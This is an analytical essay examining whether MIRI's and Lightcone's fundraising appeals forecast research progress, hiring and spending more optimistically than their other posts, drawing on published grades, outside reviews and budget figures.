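The 2016 forecasts are only a little better. Soares made them sometime earlier that year but published them in August, in a post that also announced a sizable forthcoming result on logical uncertainty. Soares may well have forecast a 5 for that area before Garrabrant made the discovery, but outsiders cannot confirm it. Soares also promised in the post to publish future forecasts early in the year, and MIRI did so in April 2017 and at the end of March 2018. The ten forecasts for those two years also have a mean error of zero.

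The poor grades for 2018 are hard to interpret because MIRI kept more of its research private that year than Garrabrant had expected. Garrabrant also credited one result to 2017, when a researcher found it, rather than 2018, when MIRI wrote it up. Counting it for 2018 would have given embedded world-models a score of 2. MIRI warned that the grades poorly reflected its overall progress, and it made no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose. The scores therefore never covered the private work on the 2017 research directions, which MIRI later said had largely failed.

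MIRI's regrouping of its research areas makes its earlier forecasts look more accurate than they were. A score depends on the largest result, so the combined score for robust delegation is the highest of the scores for Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification. The strong 2016 result in Vingean reflection therefore hides the shortfalls in the other two. MIRI pointed this out in March 2018, when it first published the grades for 2017, and explained that it had expected progress in the wrong areas and that the mistakes partly cancelled out once it merged them.

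MIRI published its full review of 2017 two days after MIRI (2018) opened the fundraiser on 26 November. The review used the merged categories and linked to the March post without repeating its warning. For 2017, it scored decision theory at 3 (forecast 3), embedded world-models at 2 (forecast 2) and robust delegation at 4 (forecast 1), so scores exceeded forecasts by a mean of 1 point. Adding these three pairs of scores and forecasts to the ten original pairs for 2015 and 2016 gives a mean error of +0.23, with a rough 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.2.

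The review also listed the 2016 forecast for embedded world-models as 3, but Soares had published a 5. The change of categories does not explain the difference, since MIRI had only renamed that area and the March post kept the 5. A copying mistake seems most likely, because 3 was the previous year's forecast. The lower figure made MIRI appear to have beaten a forecast it had only met. The review's figures alone give a mean error of +0.89 for 2015 to 2017 and no shortfalls, whereas the original five areas give +0.27 and three shortfalls.

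### How Open Philanthropy judged the same research

MIRI graded its own results, so accurate forecasts of those grades do not show that it deserved them. If MIRI had added a point to every forecast and every result, the forecast errors would have been the same. Only outside judges can test whether the grades were deserved, and Open Philanthropy's 2016 review is the best test available.

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy, after Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student supplied outside reviews. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for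 AI risk, and Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research agenda. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their findings.

They concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. More tentatively, they thought the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research they might fund.

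Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000. It cited its own uncertainty about the research, MIRI's early work drawing attention to the alignment problem, and the chance that the machine learning agenda would do better. It also wanted to compensate MIRI for the staff time the review had taken.

The reviewers and MIRI disagreed even about which work was strongest. Four of the five items concerned logical uncertainty, where MIRI gave itself the top grade for both 2015 and 2016. The paper that a reviewer singled out as technically impressive was about reflection, which MIRI graded 3 for 2015. In it, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar showed that a theorem-proving program could support a limited form of trust between reasoning systems.

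In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that neither of two papers on logical uncertainty was compelling alone, and accepted a reviewer's complaint that one of them lacked natural examples. Soares argued that their value lay in the discovery that the obvious ways of meeting MIRI's two demands conflicted, which led to logical induction. This defence is plausible, since logical induction did grow out of those papers. But MIRI had already made progress on combining the two methods when it published its grade for 2015, so hindsight probably raised that grade.

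Soares had also predicted the reviews, giving each of the four written papers between an 8% and 25% chance of a "good" verdict from an outside reviewer. The estimates for the advisers were higher for progress on MIRI's own terms, at 45% for one of the logical uncertainty papers and 50% for the reflection paper. For importance to AI risk, they were 20% and 15%.

Unlike the yearly scores, these predictions had independent judges, and they were not too optimistic. The reflection paper did better with its outside reviewer than Soares had thought likely. However, MIRI had said reviewers would probably be lukewarm whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would need far more discussion to understand the work. If so, it would be unfair to hold a lukewarm response against MIRI, but a sceptical donor would have little evidence for deciding whether it had made progress. Open Philanthropy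 acknowledged the prediction and said it had no compelling alternative way to judge.

In 2017 Dewey looked more closely at whether this kind of research would be useful. Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance after allowing for the alternatives. Dewey believed that early advanced systems would probably not fit MIRI's mathematical descriptions, and noted that few AI researchers had become advocates of the approach. Training systems to reason in ways that humans approve of seemed more promising to Dewey. Dewey still took the optimism of MIRI's staff seriously, thought an estimate as low as 1% would be a mistake, and wanted the work to continue at about its existing scale. MIRI's scores don't measure whether the research is useful for safety, because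 a result can be sizable progress on a research problem that turns out not to matter for safety.

### Why the grants grew

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years. An outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was similarly excited about MIRI's research. It had also made several grants to others in the field since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an unusually strong endorsement. Its advisers' views still left it sceptical on balance, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

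The new review is the strongest outside evidence for MIRI's top grade in 2016, but it is one person's opinion of MIRI's best result and is not evidence for the grades in other areas.

Open Philanthropy then made two more two-year grants, of $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. Both times, its view of the basic arguments for and against the grant had changed little, and a committee's combined judgement determined the amount. MIRI (2020) expected the 2020 grant, together with money still due from an earlier one, to provide $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021.

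Open Philanthropy's annual support for MIRI grew almost ninefold in four years, from $500,000. The funder reported a new technical judgement only in 2017, though a donor could easily have taken the increases as growing confidence in MIRI's results.

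## Did MIRI's appeals expect more progress than its other posts?

MIRI's scored forecasts leave out its private 2017 research directions, which it asked donors to help expand and then gave up as its main effort. The best available test for that work is to compare MIRI's fundraising appeals with what it wrote at other times.

### How to match two posts

In a matched pair, the appeal's statement about future progress can differ from its counterpart in direction (whether the organisation expects more or less progress), confidence and deadline. Suppose a lab writes in a strategy update that it may solve a problem within three years. If it writes in its appeal that it may do so within one year, it has moved the deadline. If it writes "will" instead of "may", it has expressed more confidence. If it writes only that it expects great things, readers can't tell what would count as failure.

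An organisation can learn something between two posts, so the longer the gap, the harder it is to attribute a difference between them to the request for money. MIRI's texts were about two months apart in 2016 and about seven months apart in 2017. In 2018 a research update came out four days before the appeal, and a review followed six months later. In 2019 a MIRI researcher answered readers' questions two weeks before the appeal.

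Sorting the statements also takes judgement. Ideally, the people sorting them would not know which came from the appeal, but nobody appears to have tried this with MIRI's posts. The comparison below therefore carries the risk that someone looking for a pattern will find one.

### A benchmark and a breakthrough in 2016

MIRI's strategy update that August (MIRI, 2016) gave forecasts for the rest of the year as well as the scores. Soares expected advances in logical uncertainty, naturalized induction and decision theory of similar importance to those of 2015. Soares was less sure about the new machine learning agenda, which was so young that it was hard to say whether it would produce any big breakthroughs.

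The main research target in the autumn appeal was much further away. Soares told donors about a "very ambitious" benchmark, set the year before, of developing a "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable theory of its environment. It needs unlimited computing power and treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on. A naturalized version would describe an agent that is part of that world. MIRI called logical induction a promising step in that direction, but said questions remained about how far its existing frameworks could go.

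This would have been a larger achievement than any Soares forecast in August. However, Soares presented it as an ambition and had chosen it before the appeal, so it is weak evidence that MIRI raised its expectations when writing to donors. The deadline was also four years away, while the August forecasts covered only five months. At the deadline, MIRI (2020) named two new mathematical frameworks as its most interesting public work of the year, but no finished theory of this kind.

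MIRI's strongest wording about its recent work came before the fundraiser. In August it told newsletter readers that it would soon announce a "breakthrough in logical uncertainty" (MIRI 2016). The strategy update described a "sizable" result, and the appeal described a "promising step". The newsletter may have been partly meant to prepare readers for the fundraiser, since MIRI had already told supporters that one was coming in September.

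The appeal described Open Philanthropy's criticism more mildly than it might have. Soares linked to the reviews and replied to them at length elsewhere, but in the main text he presented the dispute mostly as one about approach, saying MIRI was more pessimistic than others about aligning systems built with present-day machine learning. One reader objected in the comments that Open Philanthropy had also found the research itself unimpressive. The reader called the evidence that MIRI did good research "pretty thin" and did not think a promise to persuade experts through longer discussion could justify raising over a million dollars more. Rob Bensinger, MIRI's research communications manager, agreed that the funder's write-up was "quite critical" and not an endorsement. He also volunteered that the proof in one of the papers had taken less than a week.

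The same reader had bet Carl Shulman, another member of the forum, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. The sceptic was wrong on that narrow question, and Shulman chose MIRI as the charity to receive his winnings.

### More confidence in growth in 2017

In April 2017 MIRI called its new research directions "very preliminary and exploratory". It planned to keep the work private at least until late that year, and to decide in the autumn how much effort to put into it and whether to publish any of it. Soares expected fewer new public results than in 2015 and 2016. For two of its scores, MIRI also gave the underlying chance of large insights, which was low for naturalized induction and medium-low for decision theory.

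By December, MIRI was treating the new directions as a reason to hire. MIRI (2017) told donors that it planned to expand quickly and did not expect to run out of top-priority work for skilled researchers and engineers. It was no more confident about results than before, and it reminded readers in a footnote on the new experiments that "most things tried don't work". It gave no date in the appeal by which the new research should produce anything.

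The autumn decision had evidently favoured expansion, but donors could not see the evidence for it because the work was still private. MIRI could be confident about hiring and still cautious about results, since it can be sensible to put more money into a long shot. But a donor could easily take the confidence about hiring as a sign that the early experiments had gone well. MIRI similarly balanced its suggestion that long-time supporters consider other projects that year with the remark that it knew of no use of additional money that it considered more valuable than its own work.

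### The hopes of 2018

Soares described the new directions most fully in the research update of 22 November 2018. The aim was what MIRI called deconfusion, which means being able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. Soares gave infinity as an example. A child who hears that infinity plus eight is still infinity may ask what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 had no good answer, but a student today can learn the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. Soares thought people were still confused in this way about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

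The update was hopeful. According to Soares, nobody at MIRI expected the research to "die soon", and some hoped that it would eventually open up ways to attack every basic alignment problem. Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion before anyone built human-level AI, and told job applicants that important insights might be close. But Soares also cautioned that this was "blue sky" research that most outsiders would consider of only academic interest, and admitted that the case for progress rested on abstract arguments with little support from demonstrations.

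Four days later, MIRI (2018) opened its fundraiser with a post almost entirely about budgets, recruitment and how it had used the previous year's money. In the post, MIRI made no forecast for the new directions and described its recent public results in agent foundations as "relatively small" compared with two forthcoming papers. By the following May, MIRI was releasing one of the papers in instalments, and the other, by Soares, was still forthcoming.

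The appeal itself was much more restrained than the research update, but donors were likely to see both, because MIRI linked to the update in the appeal and announced the two together in its newsletter. MIRI could therefore present its hopes to donors without repeating them in the appeal. The update also included a hiring pitch. When Bensinger (2018) shared the update on the discussion forum LessWrong, in *On MIRI's new research directions*, a moderator said the pitch would normally be off-topic for the front page, but kept the post there for its ideas.

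In its review of 2018, published the following May with no donation drive attached, MIRI called that year's progress on the new directions "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, but also "significantly slower than we'd like", partly because of ordinary difficulties in developing software. The 2018 appeal had not mentioned the slow progress. The fundraiser opened almost eleven months into the year, so staff probably knew about the delays by then. Of all the differences between MIRI's appeals and its other posts, this omission most clearly favoured the appeal.

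The difference is still small. People can wish work were faster without having predicted that it would be, and MIRI said in the same sentence that the work had met its expectations. A donor who had read about the delays in November would have learned that the research was hard, but not that MIRI had any doubts about it.

### "Slower than expected" in 2019

MIRI went further in its next appeal (MIRI, 2019), which quoted Soares as saying that progress that year had been "slower than expected", though steady. He was disappointed at how much time had gone into clearing up confusion and had expected more exciting results sooner. MIRI was thus more negative about its research when asking for $1 million than it had been in May, when it wasn't asking for money.

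Soares described steady progress as a feeling of being less confused each week. For example, researchers might realise that order theory, the mathematics of how things can be ranked, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. Soares hoped that enough insights like this would lead to exciting results on the central problems of alignment, and expected some "reasonably soon". But Soares also noted that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research.

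Together, these two statements make the forecast hard to test. If sizeable results arrive at random, the chance of at least one in the next twelve months is about 63% at an average rate of one a year, and about 28% at one every three years. A year without one is only modest evidence against the faster rate, because it is about twice as likely at the slower rate (72% compared with 37%). Soares gave no rate and no date, so a donor could not have said in advance how many years without a sizeable result would prove the forecast wrong.

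In the appeal, Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations, also reported a large shift in his thinking around December 2018, away from the traditional approach to decision theory, which treats learning and deciding as separate problems. MIRI had no obvious fundraising reason to include this, since it implied that some earlier work had started with the wrong approach.

A MIRI researcher expressed more doubt in November 2019 than Soares did two weeks later. The researcher was answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a personal capacity and without showing the answers to colleagues first. The researcher described working on MIRI's approaches, instead of someone else's, as one of two large career gambles that might turn out badly, and reported sometimes being unsure whether MIRI's research directions were good.

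But the two are not closely comparable. Soares was describing how the research was going, while the researcher was discussing a career choice and gave no forecast to compare with "reasonably soon". The researcher also split the job between technical work and recruitment, and may have seen the programme differently from the people leading it. MIRI mentioned the discussion in the appeal as part of its recent public writing, so it was not hiding these doubts from donors.

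### Vaguer, but no rosier

The table compares the statements about future research in each appeal with those in the closest other text.

| Appeal | Size of the expected achievement | Confidence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2016 | Larger in the appeal, as an ambition | Lower in the appeal | 2020 in the appeal; end of 2016 in the strategy update |
| December 2017 | Similar | Similar about results; higher in the appeal about the value of growth | None in the appeal; end of 2017 for public research in the strategy update |
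| November 2018 | Larger in the research update | Higher in the research update | None in the appeal; before human-level AI in the research update |
| December 2019 | Similar to the May review | Lower in the appeal | "Reasonably soon" in the appeal; none in the May review |

MIRI did not plainly forecast more progress in its appeal than elsewhere in any of these years, and in 2018 it forecast less. Four comparisons are too few to rule out a modest tendency either way. Even if all four appeals had forecast more progress, that would happen by chance one time in 16 if each comparison were equally likely to go either way.

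The posts differed more regularly in their deadlines. In 2016 and 2017, MIRI made forecasts in its strategy updates that readers could check within the year, but put only distant or undated hopes in its appeals. This fits the cheap-talk model, which predicts vague claims where donors can't check them. Another, more ordinary explanation is that detailed forecasts naturally belong in a strategy update, and a December appeal comes too late for forecasts about the current year. MIRI could have included forecasts for the coming year, but it usually made those in the spring.

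Where MIRI was too hopeful about the 2017 research directions, it was hopeful in every kind of post. This suggests sincere optimism more than exaggeration aimed at donors. But donors read the other posts too. If MIRI had wanted to impress them, it could also have exaggerated in its strategy updates and newsletters, and comparing its public posts would not reveal this.

### How the 2017 research directions ended

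A year after the 2019 appeal, MIRI reported "limited progress" on the research its leaders had been most excited about. Soares said the research had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

Part of the problem was speed. MIRI believed that alignment researchers were working against a deadline, so a project that moved too slowly was worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed. A programme that needs fifteen years to finish is well worth pursuing if advanced AI is thirty years away, but not if it is ten years away. The same rate of progress can therefore go from looking steady to looking like failure when researchers change their minds about how long they have.

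The phrase "largely failed" also overstates how completely the work ended. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory, and some staff tried to rescue the projects. Others moved to different experiments or left MIRI.

Even so, the 2019 forecast was wrong. Soares had expected exciting results before long and believed the work was on a productive track. Within about a year, MIRI was disappointed with its concrete progress and was looking for a new plan. The error mattered for donors because the appeal relied partly on the forecast. MIRI had said it was optimistic that more research staff would speed up progress, and that it planned to use the money mainly to grow the research team. By the end of 2020, some of the people doing this research were leaving because MIRI no longer wanted to pursue the lines of work that suited them.

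The appeal also gave donors a reason to doubt the forecast, even if they thought Soares was honest. He admitted that he had expected results sooner than they came, then predicted them again without a firmer date.

But the admission is some evidence of MIRI's honesty. The work was private, so no outsider could have discovered that it was behind schedule, yet MIRI disclosed this during a fundraiser. The admission may have made the optimism around it more believable, but Soares plainly called the progress disappointing, and an organisation trying mainly to raise money could have reported only the good news.

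MIRI's descriptions also grew steadily less hopeful. In November 2018 nobody at MIRI expected the research to die soon. By May 2019 MIRI described progress as slower than it would have liked, by December 2019 as slower than it had expected, and by December 2020 it described the research as largely a failure. The December 2019 appeal fits this decline. If MIRI had inflated its expectations for donors, the appeal should have been more hopeful than the posts before and after it. MIRI most likely made a bad forecast in good faith.

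### What could donors check?

Secrecy began in 2017 as a limited and temporary measure for the exploratory work, but by November 2018 it was the default for most of MIRI's research.

Soares explained that the main worry was that an insight about alignment might help other people build dangerous AI sooner. If an insight were like interval arithmetic, MIRI should share it widely. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound for each number, so that users know how large their rounding errors could be, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. The worry applied to insights more like probability theory. A programmer can build a system that recognises images without thinking much about probability, but researchers relied on it heavily when they invented machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind an insight would turn out to be.

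The policy was also meant to help MIRI's researchers think. They had been holding back from ideas whose risks they had not yet thought through, and they reported that they could think more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Soares also wanted them to spend less time explaining and defending half-formed ideas to a wide audience.

These are serious reasons, and they apply whether or not MIRI was raising money. But earlier donations helped make possible a policy that gave later donors less evidence. Soares wrote that MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of its drawbacks. It now seemed workable partly because money was less of a constraint.

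Soares expected MIRI to pay the cost in lost funding "in full", but the fundraising figures don't clearly show that loss. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12% less than in 2017. The number of new donors fell by 27%, while the number of returning donors kept growing. That would make sense if newcomers found the research harder to judge than people who already trusted MIRI did. But high cryptocurrency prices had made 2017 an exceptional year, and MIRI did not explain the general policy until late November 2018, when most of the year's donors had probably already decided.

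Donors could still read MIRI's published work on agent foundations, but MIRI warned in 2020 that its public research was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. Soares had said, as a rule of thumb, that people who weren't excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new private research either. This could help donors judge whether they would like the private research, but not whether it was succeeding.

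Staff numbers were easier to check, but a growing team shows only that an organisation can recruit. Outside experts also had little information to judge by. On LessWrong, one reader wondered what an alternative to neural networks trained by gradient descent would look like, and doubted that any choice of model could avoid their complexity. Another, who was writing a dissertation on related problems, worried about duplicating work that MIRI had already done in private. Several thought secrecy made sense for this kind of research. None of the twelve comments on the post asked how donors would judge the results.

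Donors had only MIRI's own descriptions to go on, though those who followed them closely could at least see them becoming less hopeful. Outsiders learned that the project had failed only because MIRI told them. A less candid organisation with equally private research could have gone on reporting steady progress for years. Ranking alignment nonprofits by how many failures they have admitted would therefore unfairly favour those that admit the fewest.

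### The year without a fundraiser

MIRI said it skipped its 2020 fundraiser because it already had strong support and its plans were unsettled. In a short summary for LessWrong readers, it mentioned only the strong support.

Funding was probably only part of the reason MIRI held no fundraiser in 2020. MIRI reported income of roughly $6.4 million for the year, with $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the SFF and about $1.1 million from others. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million. The gap of about $1 million was as large as the sum it had set out to raise the previous December. MIRI could cover the gap with reserves and further grant money on the way, but it had also had reserves in 2019 and held a fundraiser anyway. The clearest difference in 2020 was that its main research programme had just failed and it had no definite replacement.

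This is timing selection, and it does not require dishonesty. An organisation that is unsure what it will do next has good reason not to ask strangers to pay for it. But this selection means that years with an appeal differ from other years in more than the appeal itself.

Suppose a research group honestly states its estimated chance of success every December. Over five years its estimates are 60%, 60%, 50%, 50% and 20%. It runs an appeal in each of the first four years, then publishes only a strategy update in the fifth because its plans have collapsed. The estimates in the appeals average 55%, and the one in the strategy update is 20%. Asking for money didn't change any of these estimates, but someone comparing the two kinds of post would conclude that it raised them by 35 percentage points.

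Now suppose the group does exaggerate a little, adding 5 points whenever it runs an appeal. The average in its appeals rises to 60%, and the gap grows to 40 points. In general:

observed gap = effect of asking for money + difference in real prospects

In this example, the simple comparison gives 40 points (5 + 35), eight times the true effect of asking. If the group also wrote an honest text in each appeal year, comparing it with the appeal would give the correct 5 points, because the group's real prospects would be the same for both. The simple comparison would understate the effect for an organisation that appealed only when its prospects were poor.

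MIRI's record follows the same pattern as this example. MIRI was hopeful in its appeals from 2016 to 2019, but also in its 2018 research update and May 2019 review, neither of which accompanied a donation drive. Comparing only the appeals with the bleak 2020 update would leave out those two posts and make fundraising look like a strong cause of optimism.

Matching the posts does not fully remove the problem, because there is no appeal from 2020 to match. If MIRI had badly needed money that winter, it might have reported the failure just as openly, or it might have softened the news and stressed the rescue efforts. The pairs all come from years when MIRI believed it had a good case to make, when an organisation may have the least reason to exaggerate. They could therefore understate how much MIRI would exaggerate under pressure.

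The timing of appeals also affects what donors learn, even when every appeal is accurate. A supporter who read only MIRI's formal appeals would have seen Soares's hope of exciting results in 2019 and then nothing until the next drive six years later, missing the post in between that reported the failure.

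## Do appeals' promises about hiring, budgets and plans hold up?

Hiring goals are easier to check than hopes for exciting research results, because they usually come with a number and a date. In its appeals from 2017 to 2019, MIRI made several forecasts of staff and spending, and it later published enough figures to check most of them. In the last column of the table, a minus sign means MIRI hired fewer people than forecast, and a plus sign means it spent more than forecast.

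| Forecast | Made in | Amount | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research hires, 2018–2019 | December 2017 | About 10 | 8, with a ninth due in February 2020 | −1 or −2 |
| Research hires, 2020–2021 | December 2019 | About 10 more | No final count; many departures, few hires | Far below |
| Spending in 2018 | December 2017 | $2.8 million | Just over $3.75 million | +34% |
| Spending in 2019 | December 2017 | $3.5 million | About $6 million | +71% |
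| Spending in 2019 | November 2018 | $4.8 million | About $6 million | +25% |
| Spending in 2020 | December 2019 | $6.8 million | Slightly above $7.4 million | +9% |

### MIRI's hiring goals

MIRI (2017) told donors that it expected to exceed its earlier plan to level off at 13 to 17 research staff. Its goal was to add about ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers. Two years later, MIRI (2019) had added eight, and a ninth would bring the team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. If all nine were net additions, the team grew from 11 to 20.

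In November 2018, almost halfway through the period, MIRI had added two people and told donors that ten was still "doable (though ambitious)". The following May, with three hires and no donation drive running, MIRI thought six to eight most likely. The result was at the top of that range. The November appeal was somewhat more hopeful than the May post, but MIRI had six more months of evidence when it wrote the post. "Doable" is also weaker than a prediction, and the appeal did not include the number MIRI thought most likely.

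In its 2018 appeal, MIRI also mentioned about ten candidates from its recruitment workshops with good prospects of joining full-time in 2019. Between the May count and December 2019, MIRI added five research staff. Even if all five came from that group, only about half of the candidates had joined by then.

The effect of extra money is harder to judge. In 2017 MIRI told donors that $850,000 would put it on track to fund its two-year plan. With $1.25 million, it could add people about twice as quickly if hiring went better than expected, or pay higher salaries. Donors gave $2.5 million, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). That was twice its highest target, but MIRI hired slightly fewer people than it had planned to with $850,000.

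This is consistent with the appeal, because MIRI had said it would grow faster only if it found suitable people. But it suggests that the supply of such people limited MIRI's growth more than money did. A donor who gave after MIRI had passed its second target, hoping to speed up hiring, probably sped it up less than the targets implied. MIRI argued that the surplus helped it recruit, for example by paying for workshops and competitive salaries for senior staff. Without the surplus, it might have hired fewer than eight people, but there is no way to tell from its accounts.

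MIRI did much worse on the second goal. In December 2019 it planned to keep growing at a similar rate, so it expected to add about ten research staff by the end of 2021. Then the pandemic began, and MIRI's leaders lost hope in the 2017 research directions that most of the new engineers had joined to work on. Most of the engineering staff left.

One software engineer applied to MIRI in February 2020 and impressed its recruiter by working through eight chapters of exercises in a proof-checking language. Two months later the recruiter said that MIRI had stopped hiring because of the pandemic. The next year the applicant noticed that MIRI still advertised jobs on its website, and asked about them in *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021). A MIRI board member replied that some research programmes were regrouping before hiring. The board member knew of three recent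 hires, all in niche positions assisting particular people. Staff had put off changing the advertisements because they weren't sure what to write.

MIRI (2024) wrote that in 2021 and 2022 it looked for better plans and supported its existing research on a smaller scale. It often directed researchers and engineers who did not fit its own "unusual and constrained" niches to Redwood Research, another alignment nonprofit. MIRI did not report a final count against the goal of ten, but its research team very probably shrank.

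MIRI had come within one or two hires of its first goal, so a donor in December 2019 had good reason to trust the second. But both goals depended on MIRI still wanting the same kind of staff two years later. Nearly meeting the first goal showed that MIRI could recruit engineers for a programme it believed in, but not whether the programme would last.

### Why overspending is different from optimism

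MIRI spent more than it forecast three years in a row. Its estimate for 2018, made only five weeks before the year ended, was about $250,000 too low. Spending then exceeded the top of its forecast ranges for both 2019 ($4.4 million to $5.5 million) and 2020 ($6.4 million to $7.4 million). MIRI disclosed in its 2019 appeal that it had raised its internal estimate for that year in the first quarter, within months of giving donors the lower one.

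A budget forecasts what an organisation will put into its work, but gives little information about what the work will produce. Suppose a lab expects to spend $1 million and write two papers. An unexpected gift lets it hire another researcher, and it spends $1.3 million and writes three. It spent 30% more than it budgeted, and it was too pessimistic about results. If it had spent $1.3 million and written one paper, it would have been too optimistic about results, but the budget error would have been the same.

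MIRI's overspending in 2018 was closer to the first case, at least in its cause, because donors had given far more than expected and MIRI chose to use the money. It spent about $170,000 on nine research interns and $54,000 on grants for people retraining to work on alignment. Most of the other extra programme spending went to workshops. MIRI also spent about $300,000 more than planned on a new office, partly because the landlord of the best one available wanted a tenant two months before MIRI could move in. In 2020, MIRI attributed most of the increase to relocating staff and taking precautions during the pandemic.

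Underspending can be a worse sign than overspending, because it doesn't always come from thrift. MIRI spent $1.73 million in 2016 against a forecast of $1.83 million. In 2017 it only just reached the bottom of the range it gave in April, $2.1 million to $2.5 million, because more researchers than usual had left. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, spent well below its plan in 2021 because of the pandemic.

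Comparing spending with what the money was meant to achieve can still reveal optimism about costs. MIRI's 2017 plan implied spending $6.3 million over two years while adding ten researchers. MIRI spent about $9.75 million and added eight or nine, so costs were 55% above the plan and hires 10% to 20% below it. Some of the extra money paid for other things, including raises for underpaid staff and workshops that also sent people to other AI safety groups. But a donor who cared mainly about enlarging MIRI's research team got less for each dollar than the plan implied.

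MIRI's funding targets also didn't reliably show what it would do without the money. In 2018 it asked for $500,000 to cover ordinary spending and $1.2 million to support growth toward the upper end of its projected spending range. It raised about $950,000, less than the higher target, but still spent more in 2019 than the top of that range. It could do so partly because its reserves covered about a year and a half of spending.

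### Lighthaven's break-even forecast

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit with a core team of about seven. It runs the LessWrong forum and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley converted from a hotel it bought for $16.5 million. Because Lighthaven earns money from events, its forecasts are easier to score than those of a research group. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation, published a table of forecasts and results for Lighthaven in the 2024 appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. The 2025 results come from the next year's appeal.

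| Lighthaven, in millions of dollars | 2024: forecast | 2024: result | 2025: forecast in late 2023 | 2025: forecast in late 2024 | 2025: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep and other running costs | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Mortgage interest for the year | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Revenue | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Gap for donors to fill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

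In the comments on the 2024 appeal, Habryka guessed that Lighthaven would gain or lose a small amount, "like $100k". The reported gap for the year he was forecasting was about $400,000. Both figures include the $1 million in interest due for 2025 and exclude another $1 million that Lightcone had deferred from 2024. The forecast was therefore too optimistic by at least $300,000, or about 8% of Lighthaven's costs.

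Lightcone has applied for a property tax exemption. If it receives a refund of about $300,000, the gap would shrink to the $100,000 that Habryka had guessed. But Habryka's earlier cost figures included property tax, and the 2025 forecast assumed the same level of costs, so a refund would make the forecast right only by luck.

The forecast was too low for both costs and revenue. Habryka had expected running costs to stay flat while revenue grew, because the campus had inefficiencies to remove and had paid several one-off expenses in 2024. Instead, costs rose by about $1 million, although the two appeals may not count exactly the same expenses as Lighthaven's. Revenue beat the forecast by $600,000. In 2024, costs and revenue had also exceeded the forecast, each by $800,000, so the forecast of the gap between them was exactly right.

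Habryka's older forecast for 2025 was more accurate than the newer one. In late 2023 Habryka expected a gap of $600,000. A year later, after seeing demand grow much faster than expected, Habryka cut the forecast to zero. The actual gap was $400,000. One case isn't enough to show that good news makes forecasters overreact, but a donor can guard against that by looking up what an organisation expected before its latest good year.

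The break-even guess influenced at least one gift. A reader who cared mainly about the website had thought that most donations would go to Lighthaven. Habryka replied that this was backwards, since Lighthaven nearly paid for itself if one ignored the deferred interest. The reader then doubled their donation, partly because of that answer. In 2025 Lightcone used about $3.1 million in donations, with $1.7 million going to LessWrong and other projects and $1.4 million to Lighthaven, including the deferred interest. Habryka was right that most of the money would go elsewhere, and had openly excluded the interest. But the interest was a real expense, and including it brought Lighthaven's share of donations to about 45%.

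Lightcone's forecast of its total need was much more accurate. It asked for $3 million to cover twelve months, in three steps of $1 million that would fund it until May, November and the end of 2025. The drive raised just over $2 million, enough for the first two steps. In mid-2025 the SFF and another grantmaker, the EA Infrastructure Fund, gave more money, which let Lightcone pay the deferred interest without an expensive loan. Its net spending for the year was within about 3% of the forecast. For 2026 it asked for at least $2 million, in line with what it had told donors a year earlier, and hoped for $3 million.

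### Plans that changed or disappeared

Spending always turns up in someone's accounts. A planned project can simply vanish, and readers will notice only if they go back to the earlier post. Lightcone's 2024 appeal included a list of things that Habryka wanted time and money for:

| Idea in the 2024 appeal | What Lightcone reported a year later |
|---|---|
| AI tools for writing, research and tutoring on LessWrong | Shelved after a two-month trial in late 2024; proposed again for 2026 |
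| A research institute like Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed | Not mentioned |
| Better systems for helping donors fund work on AI risk | Less work than in earlier years, for lack of money; took on an existing fund |
| Work aimed more directly at policy | Websites for a forecast of AI's future and for a report on US politics |
| A better review system for alignment research | Not mentioned |

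Two of the five ideas disappeared without explanation, but Lightcone had not promised any of them. Habryka warned in the same appeal that Lightcone would quite likely not make any of them a substantial focus in the next year or two, and complained that donors tend to become attached to the exact plans an organisation had when they gave.

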